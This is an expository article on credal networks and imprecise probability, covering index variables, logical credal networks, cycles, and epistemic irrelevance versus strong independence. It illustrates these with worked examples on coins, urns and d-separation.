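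The main practical benefit is that algorithms for separately specified networks can then handle linked sets. For a global specification, however, the index needs one value for each listed network and an arrow to every node. Antonucci admits that this description only seems local. Cano and colleagues note that the imprecise Dirichlet model needs an index with infinitely many values, because the hypothetical records can be divided in any proportions. They therefore keep only the cases in which all the hypothetical records are alike, which lowers the upper probability in their example from 0.8 to 0.75.

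Antonucci also shows that the index can be an ordinary random variable whose value is missing for unknown reasons. Suppose an official at the mint knows the coin's bias and has not disclosed it. If her silence might depend on the bias, a cautious person can't rely on the prior probabilities of the two biases and must consider each. The "conservative inference rule" therefore computes the answer for every possible value of the missing variable. Antonucci proves that, for an index node, this rule gives the same results as updating the credal network.

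### Indices without probabilities

The "regimes" mentioned earlier, which label the distributions in a family but have no probabilities themselves, are part of a notation called extended conditional independence. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2016), the statistician Philip Dawid introduced it in 1979 and 1980 to cover random and non-random variables together. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) uses σ for the operating regime.

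For the coin, σ is the bias. The second toss is independent of the first given σ, because the tosses are independent under each bias. It is not independent of σ, because its probability of heads depends on the bias. The DAG condition for any credal set can be written in the same way, by letting σ label the set's members and requiring each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents and σ.

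The notation can also express which choices are linked. If two coins have unknown biases, σ has one component for each coin, and each toss depends only on its coin's component. The local choices are free if every value of one component can occur with every value of the other. If one coin is tossed twice, the components for the two tosses are always equal.

The usual rules for reasoning about independence need care here. Ordinary independence is symmetric, but σ has no distribution, so we cannot ask whether its distribution changes when we learn the result of a toss. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* reports that deductions by the usual rules are valid if no non-random variable appears in the first position of any premise or conclusion and one further condition holds. That condition is met, for example, if there are discretely many regimes or if the random variables are discrete, as they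 are in the coin example.

Another option is to give the index a distribution, which turns the larger graph into an ordinary Bayesian network. The next table compares the options for the coin.

| Treatment of the bias | Two heads | Second toss heads, given first toss heads |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be low or high, no averages | 0.04 or 0.64 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Any probability of "high" | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
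| Probability of "high" between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Probability of "high" exactly 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

An exact prior removes all the ambiguity and makes the tosses dependent for anyone who doesn't know the bias, as in the average of the mint's two distributions. Such a prior is reasonable if the person has evidence about how often the mint makes each kind of coin. Without that evidence, 0.5 is the kind of arbitrary number that credal sets are meant to avoid. The third row shows the intermediate case, where the person has some evidence about the bias but not enough for an exact prior.

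### Bounds on logical formulas

In a logical credal network, the modeller lists bounds on probabilities and the graph follows from the list, whereas in the models so far the modeller drew the graph first and then added numbers. In *Logical Credal Networks*, Qian, Marinescu and colleagues (2021) allow bounds on the probability of any logical formula, with or without a condition. In one of their examples, about friendship, smoking and cancer, two people with a common friend are friends with probability at least 0.5, and if two people are friends, the probability that exactly one of them smokes is at most 0.2.

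Bounds are usually too weak without some judgement of independence, as De Bock's example of two coins showed. Qian and colleagues derive independencies from the form of the constraints. They draw an arrow from each proposition in a condition to each proposition in the formula conditioned on it. They also draw arrows in both directions between propositions that appear together in a formula outside the condition, unless the modeller switches this off. Each proposition is then independent, given its parents, of every proposition that is neither its parent nor its descendant. In the example, whether Tim has cancer is independent of all the other variables given whether he smokes. If the constraints describe a Bayesian network, this rule reduces to the ordinary Markov condition.

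As with the DAG condition, every distribution in the set must satisfy these independencies individually. But the bounds can link choices at different nodes. In another example, P(a) lies between 0.2 and 0.3, P(b | a) between 0.6 and 0.7, and P(b | not a) between 0.1 and 0.2. These bounds allow P(b) to range from 0.20 to 0.35. A second source reports that P(b) is between 0.3 and 0.4. If P(a) is 0.2, the other two probabilities must now take their highest values, 0.7 and 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. If P(a) is 0.3, more combinations of their values are allowed. An ordinary credal network cannot include the second report, since the table for B already describes how often b occurs.

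Some lists of bounds do not fit a DAG well. Suppose four houses stand in a square, and for each adjacent pair the modeller has bounds on the probability that someone is at home in at least one of the two. The rule makes each pair of opposite houses independent given the other two houses. No DAG displays exactly these two independencies. A DAG that represents every such set needs five of the six possible arrows and displays only one of the independencies. An undirected graph with four edges displays both.

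*Markov Conditions and Factorization in Logical Credal Networks* (Cozman, 2023) shows that the distributions factorise one group of variables at a time if the graph has no directed cycles and every combination of values has positive probability. In the smoking example, the factors are the probabilities of the friendships, of the smoking habits given the friendships, and of each person's cancer given the smoking habits. Logical rules often make some combinations impossible, and the factorisation can then fail. Cozman addresses this by putting the variables of each strict rule into one group and deleting the impossible combinations, which works if all the remaining combinations have positive probability.

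### Directed cycles

A list of bounds can produce a directed cycle. Suppose ten people sit in a circle, and the bounds describe how likely each is to believe a rumour given whether the person on their left believes it. Each person is then a descendant of every other, so no one has non-descendants and the Markov condition gives no independencies. Cozman considers this too weak.

A global Markov condition works better here. To test whether a set of variables separates two others, one keeps only these variables and their ancestors, joins any two parents of a common child, removes the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the set blocks every path between the two. In the circle, each person has only one parent, so the result is an undirected ring. Each person's belief is therefore independent of the other seven people's beliefs given the two neighbours' beliefs. For a DAG, the global condition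 is equivalent to the ordinary one.

With cycles, the two conditions can contradict each other. Suppose two shops set their prices in response to each other, and each shop's costs affect its own price. Both conditions make the two shops' costs independent. The local condition also makes the first shop's price independent of the second shop's costs, given the first shop's costs and the second shop's price. The global condition doesn't, because the first shop's price and the second shop's costs are both parents of the second shop's price. Instead, it makes the two shops' costs independent given both prices. Cozman cites a theorem by Peter Spirtes that supports the global condition. Under this theorem, a positive distribution is a product of factors, one for each variable and its parents, exactly when it satisfies the global condition.

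Cozman therefore proposes a new meaning for logical credal networks, in which every distribution must satisfy the bounds and the global condition. Merging the variables of each cycle into a single node leaves a graph without directed cycles, which gives a factorisation. He leaves open whether the merged nodes break down further in a way that the graph shows.

Cozman, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with cycles in graph-based probabilistic models*, address this problem using Jan Koster's theory of graphs that mix directed and undirected edges. They obtain a Gibbs factorisation, which writes a distribution as a product of functions of small groups of variables. These functions need not be conditional probabilities, so a modeller can't simply attach a local credal set to each one. *Gibbs and Markov properties of graphs* had already proved that such a factorisation is equivalent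 to the graph's Markov property for positive densities on general graphs with directed and undirected edges and cycles.

Cozman and colleagues also study models in which an equation determines each variable from its parents. The global condition can fail when such models have cycles, and they connect this failure to imprecise probabilities after an intervention, which is a change made from outside the system.

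An intervention can produce imprecision. For example, one shop tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open on Sunday, and a second shop does whatever the first does, so both are open with probability 1/2. The first shop is then ordered to copy the second instead of tossing the coin. The two rules hold whether both shops are open or both are closed, but they do not determine how often each outcome occurs, so the probability that both are open can be anything from 0 to 1.

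## Independence as a property of the whole set

Complete independence is a condition on every member of a credal set, and strong independence is a condition on its extreme points. Walley instead calls Y irrelevant to X when learning Y leaves the person's set of beliefs about X unchanged, with no condition on any individual member. Levi had roughly this in mind when he defended averages against Luce's objection.

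### Irrelevance in one direction and in both

Let K(X | z) be the set of distributions for X that results from conditioning every member of the credal set on Z = z. Y is epistemically irrelevant to X given Z if K(X | y, z) and K(X | z) have the same convex hull for all values y and z. Equivalently, every bet on X has the same lower expectation given y and z as given z alone. X and Y are epistemically independent given Z if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other. If the credal set has only one member and we ignore conditioning events of probability zero, both definitions reduce to ordinary conditional independence.

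The mint's two coins meet the definition when the person's set of distributions is the whole convex hull of the low and high distributions. Seeing how the first coin lands changes the probability of heads on the second under nearly every distribution in the set, but the range of those probabilities stays the same.

Strong independence guarantees epistemic independence if every distribution gives positive probability to each value of each variable. At an extreme point, learning y does not change the distribution of X. Conditioning an average of extreme points on y changes the weights but not each point's distribution of X, so the result is another average of the same distributions of X. The guarantee can fail when some probabilities are zero, as in the example by de Campos and Moral, where learning one of two strongly independent variables reveals the other.

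Epistemic irrelevance can also be lost when a person rules out some members of her set, whereas a graph that satisfies the DAG condition for a set satisfies it for every subset. Suppose the person holding the hull learns that the weight on the high distribution is between 0.3 and 0.6. Her probability of heads on the second coin now ranges from 0.38 to 0.56, or from 0.58 to 0.71 if the first coin lands heads. The first coin has become relevant to the second, so a graph that expresses irrelevance in Walley's sense may need a new arrow when she becomes less uncertain.

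### The betting rationale

Walley's theory starts from the prices at which a person would buy and sell bets. The lower expectation of a bet is the highest price she would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which she would sell it. If her probability for heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, she would pay up to $20 for a ticket that returns $100 on heads, sell it for $80 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Y is irrelevant to X when learning Y doesn't change any of her prices for bets on X. We can ask her whether this is so without asking which distributions are in her set.

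De Bock notes that prices cannot express complete independence in this way. Its definition refers to individual distributions, and a set has the same prices as its convex hull. (Cozman's bookmaker example relied on choices among several options, which carry more information than prices.)

Treating independence as a property of the whole set suits the reading on which the set itself is the person's belief. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Independent Natural Extension*, consider an expert who says only that information about one variable would not affect her beliefs about another. She has probably never considered an ideal joint distribution, and her knowledge may be imprecise however carefully someone questions her. If the modeller assumes that a correct distribution exists and makes the variables independent, the model may support stronger conclusions than the expert would accept. De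 Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) likewise argue, in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, that an expert's beliefs need not come from an ideal Bayesian network whose numbers she has not managed to state.

The case is weaker when the variables come from physical processes. Tosses of two coins in different rooms are unrelated, so a distribution under which one toss predicts the other seems wrong even to someone who does not know either coin's bias. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, agree that strong independence is usually right for such processes. They disagree about cases with no underlying random mechanism. Walley expects epistemic irrelevance and independence to be the most widely applicable concepts there. Couso and Moral think strong independence still applies if the processes producing the two values are causally unrelated.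 All three accepted that nobody had yet found a betting justification for strong independence that did not assume a random mechanism. Cozman's later work on choice functions offers such a justification for complete independence, and De Bock considers it promising.

### Three urns

Irrelevance can hold in one direction only. Couso and colleagues show this with urns of ten balls, and Kinney retells the example with a hundred balls in each urn. Urn A contains 50 red balls, 20 white ones and 30 that could be either colour. Urns B and C each contain 30 red balls, 30 white ones and 40 that could be either, and the mix in B may differ from the mix in C. Someone draws a ball from A. If it is red, she draws a second ball from B, and if it is white, from C.

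After a red first ball, the probability that the second is red equals the proportion of red balls in B, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. After a white first ball, it equals the proportion in C, which has the same range. Before the first draw, the probability is an average of the two proportions, so it also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The first colour is therefore irrelevant to the second.

To check the other direction, let a, b and c be the proportions of red balls in the three urns. By Bayes' rule,

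P(first red | second red) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)c).

If A has 80 red balls, B has 70 and C has 30, the probability that the first ball was red, given that the second was red, is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. If they have 50, 30 and 70, it is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. Before anyone saw the second ball, the probability that the first was red lay between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Observation | Event | Range before | Range after |
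|---|---|---|---|
| First ball red | second ball red | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| First ball white | second ball red | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Second ball red | first ball red | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Second ball white | first ball red | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

The odds form of Bayes' rule explains the asymmetry. The first colour determines which urn the second ball comes from, but the person knows the same things about B and C, so her range for the probability that the second ball is red doesn't depend on the urn. A red second ball multiplies the odds that the first was red by b/c. She doesn't know whether B has more red balls than C, so this ratio could be anything from 3/7 to 7/3. She knows that the second colour is evidence about the first, but not whether a red second ball makes a red first ball more or less likely.

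Her range widens whichever colour the second ball turns out to be, which Couso and colleagues call dilation. She can therefore know in advance that seeing the second ball will make her less certain about the first.

If the person also judges the second colour irrelevant to the first, she must rule out some compositions of the urns. Kinney gives one that she can keep, with 68 red balls in A, 69 in B and 37 in C. The probability that the first ball was red is then 0.80 if the second is red and 0.51 if it is white, both within the original range. But the draws are far from independent under this composition, because the second ball is red with probability 0.69 after a red first ball and 0.37 after a white one. The draws are independent only when B and C contain the same number of red balls. Kinney calls a condition on each member "pointwise" and a condition on the whole set "setwise". This composition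 can belong to a set that satisfies epistemic independence, but not to one that satisfies complete independence.

### How much each judgement adds

Couso and colleagues compare how several judgements affect the probability that two balls have the same colour. The first ball is red with probability 0.5 to 0.8, and the second with probability 0.3 to 0.7.

| What the person judges or knows | Lower probability | Upper probability |
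|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the draws are related | 0 | 1 |
| The draws are independent, but someone paints the undecided balls after the draw, in an unknown way | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| The first colour is irrelevant to the second | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Each colour is irrelevant to the other | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The draws are independent, and the urns' contents are unknown | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| The same, and all the undecided balls in both urns have one colour | 0.50 | 0.62 |

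In the second row, the person knows the draws are independent, but the colours may not be. If both balls are unpainted, which happens with probability 0.12, the painter may always give them the same colour or always give them different ones. Learning that the first ball is red widens the range of probabilities that the second is red from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.21–0.79, so the colours are not epistemically independent.

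In the fourth row, irrelevance must hold in both directions. The upper bound, 40/59, comes from a distribution in which the first ball is red with probability 40/59. The second ball is red with probability 0.7 if the first is red and 7/19 if the first is white. By Bayes' rule, the first ball is red with probability 0.8 if the second is red and 0.5 if the second is white. These are the two ends of the original range, so any stronger dependence would make the second colour relevant to the first.

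In the last row the contents of the two urns are linked, as when someone tosses one coin twice. Neither colour is relevant to the other, so the sets in the last three rows all satisfy epistemic independence, and they all have the same ranges for each ball. Several joint sets can fit the same judgement of irrelevance, so Walley takes the largest. For two variables, the largest set under which each is irrelevant to the other is called the independent natural extension. "Natural extension" is Walley's general term for the least committal model that agrees with a person's stated judgements.

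### Two variables with the same narrow range

In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman uses an example from Walley's book to show what the independent natural extension adds to the strong extension. X and Y are yes-or-no variables, and the probabilities of x and y each lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The strong extension has four extreme points, one for each combination of endpoints. The independent natural extension has those four and two more.

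| Extreme point | x and y | x only | y only | neither | X and Y match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) = 0.4, p(y) = 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| p(x) = 0.4, p(y) = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| p(x) = 0.5, p(y) = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| p(x) = 0.5, p(y) = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First added point | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Second added point | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 |

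Under the first added point, y has probability 1/2 if x is true and 2/5 if x is false. Both values are allowed for y, and by symmetry the same holds for x given y. The variables are positively dependent, as strongly as the two ranges permit. Under the second added point, they are negatively dependent.

The probability that X and Y match (both true or both false) therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.52 in the strong extension and between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.455 and 0.556) in the independent natural extension, a range about five times as wide.

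To prove that no distribution in the larger set can exceed 5/9, let m be the smaller of the probabilities of "x only" and "y only".

1. Given x, the probability of y is at most 1/2, so "x and y" is no more probable than "x only". By symmetry, it is no more probable than "y only" either, so its probability is at most m.
2. Given not-y, the probability of x is at least 2/5, so "neither" is at most 1.5 times as probable as "x only". By symmetry the same holds for "y only", so the probability of "neither" is at most 1.5m.
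3. The probability of a match is therefore at most 2.5m. Since m is at most half the probability of a mismatch, a match is at most 1.25 times as probable as a mismatch, which gives an upper bound of 1.25/2.25 = 5/9.

The two extensions give the same bounds for some events. In both, the probability that x and y are both true lies between 0.16 and 0.25. De Cooman and colleagues prove that, in the independent natural extension, the lower probability of a combination such as "x and y" is the product of the separate lower probabilities, and likewise for upper probabilities. The two extensions give different bounds for events such as a match, which depend on how the variables vary together.

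Under Walley's definition, independence does not conflict with convexity. Each constraint is a linear inequality, such as P(x, y) ≤ P(x, not y), and any average of distributions that satisfy a linear inequality satisfies it too. The product formula multiplies unknown probabilities, so an average of distributions that satisfy it can violate it. A person who adopts this definition can therefore hold a convex set without making an exception for the averages.

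### Deriving a bound from bets

One can derive the lower bound of 5/11 without mentioning any distribution. A gamble is a bet with a stated gain or loss for each outcome, and it is desirable to a person if she strictly prefers it to not betting. A set of desirable gambles can represent her beliefs in place of a credal set. *Credal networks under epistemic irrelevance using sets of desirable gambles* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2013) lists four requirements for a rational set. The set must exclude every gamble that can't gain anything and include every gamble that can gain and can't lose. It must also include all positive multiples of any gamble in it and the sum of any two gambles in it.

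A person finds a gamble desirable given y if she now finds it desirable with the condition that it is called off unless y is true. X is irrelevant to Y if adding such a condition about X to a gamble on Y never changes whether she finds it desirable.

In the example, the lower probability of x is 0.4, so the person is willing to accept a gamble that wins $3 if x is true and loses $2 otherwise. The upper probability is 0.5, so she also accepts a gamble that wins $3 if x is false and loses $3 otherwise. The same holds for y. Since each variable is irrelevant to the other, she also accepts the gambles on one variable conditional on either value of the other.

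| Gamble | x and y | x only | y only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If y is true: win $3 on x, lose $2 on not-x | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| If x is true: win $3 on y, lose $2 on not-y | +3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| If y is false: win $3 on not-x, lose $3 on x | 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| If x is false: win $3 on not-y, lose $3 on y | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | +6 | −5 | −5 | +6 |

Together, the gambles win $6 if X and Y match and lose $5 if they do not, so they break even when a match has probability 5/11. Each gamble is exactly at the limit of what she accepts, so she would want a tiny extra payment for each, which commits her to betting on a match at any rate below 5/11. If she also assumed that the correct distribution makes X and Y independent, she would have to accept rates up to 0.50. This extra commitment does not follow from her prices for X, her prices for Y and the judgement that each is irrelevant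 to the other.

### Changing one variable's range

The independent natural extension links the variables in a way that can cause mistakes when someone revises the model. In Cozman's continuation of the example, an expert reports that the probability of y is exactly 2/5. A modeller who considers X and Y independent might change the probability of y in each of the six extreme points and keep the conditional probabilities of x. Under the first added point, x has probability 1/2 given y and 2/5 given not-y, so the probability of y given x becomes 5/11. Under the second added point, it becomes 8/23. The probability of y is exactly 0.4, but once the modeller learns x it ranges from about 0.35 to 0.45, so the variables are no longer epistemically independent.

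Rebuilding the set from the new ranges avoids the mistake. If y has probability exactly 0.4, irrelevance requires it to have probability 0.4 given x and given not-x too. X and Y are then independent under every distribution in the new set, and the range for a match shrinks to 0.50–0.52. The larger set therefore differs from the strong extension only when both variables are ambiguous.

Cozman considers it a defect that we can't revise our beliefs about one variable separately. To fix this, he proposes a stronger Markov condition, also based on epistemic independence, which leads back to strong independence. Someone who starts from prices may be less concerned, since new information about Y is a reason to work out the consequences again.

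### The Markov condition in this form

In a credal network, the Markov condition requires that each variable's non-descendants be epistemically irrelevant to it given its parents. This means that once a person knows the values of the parents, learning about the other non-descendants doesn't change her set of probability distributions for the variable.

The irrelevant natural extension is the largest joint set that agrees with the local sets and meets this condition. Writing nd(Xᵢ) for the non-descendants of Xᵢ, including its parents, it consists of every joint distribution P such that, for every variable Xᵢ and all values of its non-descendants,

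P(Xᵢ | nd(Xᵢ)) is in K(Xᵢ | πᵢ).

The complete extension also requires P(Xᵢ | nd(Xᵢ)) to be the same whatever the values of the non-parents. In the irrelevant natural extension, it may change with those values as long as it stays within the local set. De Bock therefore describes epistemic irrelevance as a notion of "almost" independence, which could be more realistic when a modeller assumes exact independence only for convenience. In his example of two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, one of the allowed distributions is that each coin is fair but the two land differently three times out of four.

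If a graph has two nodes and no arrow, each node is a non-descendant of the other, so the condition requires irrelevance in both directions. The irrelevant natural extension is then the independent natural extension. If there is an arrow in either direction, the condition requires no irrelevance. No graph over the two colours in the three-urn example therefore displays their one-way irrelevance.

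With three variables, a missing arrow can express irrelevance in one direction. In De Bock's chain smoking → lung cancer → test result, once it is known whether someone has cancer, learning whether they smoke does not change beliefs about the test result, but learning the test result may still change beliefs about whether they smoke. Suppose that between 50% and 80% of people with lung cancer smoke, and that the test detects cancer with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in both smokers and nonsmokers. The irrelevant natural extension allows the detection rates for the two groups to differ within this range. For someone who has cancer and tests positive, the probability of smoking then ranges from 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44, to 0.72/0.86, or about 0.84.

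Reversing both arrows would require the test to be irrelevant to smoking, but not smoking to be irrelevant to the test. For a single distribution the two chains have the same M(G), but on this reading they express different judgements. De Bock considers this an advantage, because people who draw such graphs care about the direction of the arrows even when the independencies are the same. He also quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who doubted that irrelevance must be symmetric.

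The effect also appears in the four-variable chain W → X → Y → Z. The probability of y given w lies between 0.48 and 0.59 in both the strong extension and the irrelevant natural extension, but the two extensions give different bounds when an earlier variable is inferred from a later one.

| Probability of w given y | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extension | 0.200 | 0.372 |
| Irrelevant natural extension | 0.188 | 0.381 |

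In the strong extension, Y depends on X in the same way whether or not w is true. Since w makes x less likely and x never makes y more likely, y can never be evidence against w. In the irrelevant natural extension, the probability of y given x may depend on w. The lower bound on the probability of w given y uses the lowest values of that probability when w is true and the highest when w is false, which makes y weak evidence against w. The two intervals differ little here, but under the second, y could be evidence for or against w.

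De Cooman and colleagues report that, for trees (graphs in which each node has at most one parent), the two approaches agree whenever reasoning runs forward from observed variables. They used simulations to measure the extra imprecision from reasoning backward.

### What follows from the definition

De Cooman and colleagues proved that, for trees, one can build the least committal joint model step by step, from the nodes without children back to the root. At each node, one combines the models for its children's branches by taking their independent natural extension, given the node's value, then averages the result over the node's own local set, as in the law of total probability. Their Markov condition is slightly stronger, since it applies to whole branches as well as to single nodes. They proved that the joint model agrees with the local sets and that, under mild conditions, updating it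 cannot produce beliefs that conflict with the local sets or with one another. Their updating algorithm takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The construction needs the independent natural extension of more than two variables, which Walley had not defined. *Independent Natural Extension* defines it and compares two definitions of independence. Under the first, learning the values of any group of variables leaves beliefs about any other group unchanged. The second requires this only for beliefs about each single variable outside the group. Some models satisfy only the second, but the least committal model is the same for both. The strong extension satisfies both but is usually more committal.

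De Bock and de Cooman extended the theory from trees to all DAGs. For each node, they take every gamble in its local set of desirable gambles, condition it on fixed values of all the node's non-descendants, and include all positive multiples and sums of the results. This applies the method of the table of four gambles to a whole network. They proved that it produces the smallest set of desirable gambles that is rational, agrees with the local sets and meets the Markov condition. The theorem also covers conditions with probability zero. The set satisfies all the standard rules for reasoning about independence except symmetry, so a directed criterion must replace d-separation.

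De Bock later restated these results in terms of probabilities and expectations. One result characterises the irrelevant natural extension by its lower expectations alone. Given a variable's parents, the lower expectation of any bet on that variable must equal the one from its local set, and also learning the values of its other non-descendants must not change it. The irrelevant natural extension has the smallest lower expectations of any system that meets these requirements. Since this description does not mention probabilities, it also makes sense for someone who regards lower expectations as buying prices and does not believe there is a correct distribution.

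One can also calculate some bounds in stages if the variables can be split into an earlier and a later group so that every earlier variable is an ancestor of every later one. One first finds the lower expectation of a bet for each combination of earlier values, then takes the lower expectation of those results. De Bock, in *Reintroducing Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, calls this an extension of the law of iterated expectation.

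In the three-urn example, the arrow runs from the first colour to the second. If the first ball is red, the balls match with probability at least 0.3, because B contains at least 30 red balls. If it is white, the same bound holds because C contains at least 30 white balls. The lower probability of a match is therefore 0.3, whatever urn A contains. The method fails for the strong extension of two unrelated draws, because the worst case after a red ball and the worst case after a white ball require different contents for the same urn. In that case, the lower probability of a match is 0.38.

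These larger sets can be very complicated. The strong extension of the four-variable chain has 128 extreme points, but Cozman reports that the largest set for the same chain has more than six million if the Markov condition requires epistemic independence. A list of linear inequalities can still describe such a set, but De Bock notes that the list grows exponentially with the number of variables.

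## Which independencies can be read off the graph

We can read independencies off the graph of a single distribution by d-separation. Whether we can do the same for a credal set depends on which kind of independence the missing arrows express.

Under the DAG condition, every member of the set factorises along the graph, so any independence that follows from d-separation holds under every member and is therefore a complete independence. Because this is true of each member separately, it also applies to sets that are not convex and to sets in which the choice at one node limits the choice at another. If every member gives every combination of values a positive probability, d-separation also guarantees epistemic independence. When X d-separates W from Z, learning w in addition to x doesn't change the probability of z under any member, so it doesn't change the set of these probabilities.

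Variables that are not d-separated can still be independent in some distributions in the set. In the chain W → X → Y → Z, W and Z are not d-separated when no variable is known. But the probability of y ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 given x and from 0.5 to 0.6 given not-x, and W and Z are independent in any distribution where both probabilities are 0.5.

### d-separation in strong extensions

A strong extension can contain averages that do not factorise, so the argument above does not cover all its members. Theorem 2 of *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* states that d-separation still guarantees strong independence if every combination of values has positive probability. This is because every extreme point of the strong extension is a product of local distributions, so d-separated variables are independent at every extreme point, which is all strong independence requires. The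 same reasoning applies to any credal set whose extreme points all factorise along the graph.

Strong independence guarantees epistemic independence when all these probabilities are positive, so d-separation does too. In the chain, X d-separates W from Z, and the probability of z given x ranges from 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Suppose one extreme point gives 0.34 and has p(w) = 0.2, another gives 0.50 and has p(w) = 0.3, and both use 0.1 for x given w and 0.9 for x given not-w. In their equal average, the probability of z given x is about 0.436 if w is true and 0.415 if it is false, so W and Z are dependent given x. But every average of extreme points gives a value between 0.34 and 0.50, so the range is the same whether or not w is known.

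### One added distribution

If the Markov condition instead requires each variable to be epistemically independent of its non-descendants given its parents, variables can be d-separated without being epistemically independent, as Example 1 in Cozman's *Separation Properties* shows.

A group of experts models a domain with the four-variable chain and its usual intervals. They start with extreme points of the strong extension but allow only two tables for Z, which leaves 64 distributions. In one table, z has probability 0.7 when y is true and 0.2 when y is false. In the other, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. The experts then add one distribution, p\*, under which the probabilities at each node may depend on variables other than the parent. The table compares the distributions for cases in which x is true.

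| Distribution | y | z given y | z given not-y | z overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 64 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.7 or 0.8 | 0.2 or 0.1, respectively | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| p\*, if w is true | 0.400 | 0.781 | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| p\*, if w is false | 0.401 | 0.711 | 0.143 | 0.371 |

Every number under p\* lies inside the interval for its node, and the enlarged set still satisfies the Markov condition. W and Y are epistemically independent given X, and the pair (W, X) is epistemically independent of Z given Y.

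The lower probability of z given x alone is 8501/22707, or about 0.374, and it comes from p\*. Given x and w, it is 0.38, which comes from the original distributions. Given x and not-w, it is about 0.371. Learning W therefore changes the beliefs about Z slightly, even though x is known and X d-separates W from Z. A reasoner who ignores W because of the graph will get the wrong bound.

The cause is that in the original 64 distributions, a low probability of z given y always goes with a high probability of z given not-y, but p\* makes both fairly low when w is false. The Markov condition doesn't detect this because it compares the range of each probability separately, and neither range changes. But the probability of z given x depends on both.

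### Contraction

For a single distribution, one can prove that d-separation implies independence by starting with the independencies in the Markov condition and using a few general rules to derive others. For the chain, deriving that W is independent of Z given X takes four steps.

1. By the Markov condition, W is irrelevant to Y given X.
2. Also by the Markov condition, the pair (W, X) is irrelevant to Z given Y. By weak union, W is irrelevant to Z given X and Y.
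3. By a rule called contraction, these two statements combine into one, that W is irrelevant to the pair (Y, Z) given X.
4. By decomposition, a variable that is irrelevant to a pair is irrelevant to each part, so W is irrelevant to Z given X.

The experts' set satisfies the statements in steps 1 and 2 but not the one in step 3. Under a single distribution, the probabilities of Y and of Z given Y determine the joint probabilities, so anything that changes neither can't change the joint. For a set of distributions, the ranges of these probabilities don't determine which values occur together in the same distribution.

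*Graphoid properties of epistemic irrelevance and independence* (Cozman and Walley, 2005) gives a simple example of the failure. Someone tosses a fair coin and then draws a ball from one of two urns. One urn has two red balls and one blue ball, and the other has one red ball and two blue ones. A rule determines which urn to use after heads and which after tails. A second fair coin was tossed beforehand to decide whether the rule uses the same urn in both cases or different urns, but nothing is known about which urn goes with which outcome.

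| What the person knows | Probability of a red ball |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5/12 to 7/12 |
| The rule uses the same urn in both cases | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| The rule uses different urns | exactly 1/2 |
| How the first coin landed | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| How the first coin landed, and which kind of rule it is | 1/3 to 2/3 |

The kind of rule is irrelevant to how the first coin lands. Once that result is known, the kind of rule is also irrelevant to the colour, because learning that the urns differ does not reveal which one goes with heads. By contraction, the kind of rule would be irrelevant to the coin and the colour together. But if the urns differ and the result of the toss is unknown, the fair coin makes each urn equally likely, so a red ball has probability exactly 1/2.

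Contraction has two versions when irrelevance can hold in only one direction. Direct contraction, as Cozman and Walley call it, concerns what one variable is irrelevant to, and it can fail. Reverse contraction concerns what is irrelevant to one variable. If B is irrelevant to A, and C is irrelevant to A given B, then B and C together are irrelevant to A. This always holds, because beliefs about A are the same given b and c as given b alone, and the same given b alone as given neither.

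Reverse contraction applies to the experts' set too. Y is irrelevant to W given X, and Z is irrelevant to W given X and Y, so Y and Z together are irrelevant to W given X. Once x is known, learning z therefore doesn't change the experts' beliefs about W. Learning w does change their beliefs about Z, so the d-separation statement holds in only one direction.

Cozman and Walley think the failure of direct contraction is not a fault in the definition. They point out that Judea Pearl and Philip Dawid's arguments for contraction as a general principle of irrelevance support only the reverse version. The direct version follows from the reverse version if irrelevance is symmetric, but that assumption is in dispute. De Bock argues that direct contraction is unreasonable as an axiom because it requires beliefs about two variables together to follow from beliefs about one and conditional beliefs about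 the other. He thinks the common practice of judging definitions of independence by the rules they satisfy is mistaken.

### The other rules

A relation that satisfies all the usual rules for independence is called a graphoid. Cozman and Walley checked which of these rules hold for epistemic irrelevance, in both directions, and for epistemic independence. The table covers the case where every combination of values has positive lower probability.

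| Rule | Ordinary independence | Irrelevance, direct | Irrelevance, reverse | Epistemic independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: if A is irrelevant to B, B is irrelevant to A | holds | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Decomposition: from a pair to each part | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Weak union: from a pair to one part, given the other | holds | holds | holds | holds |
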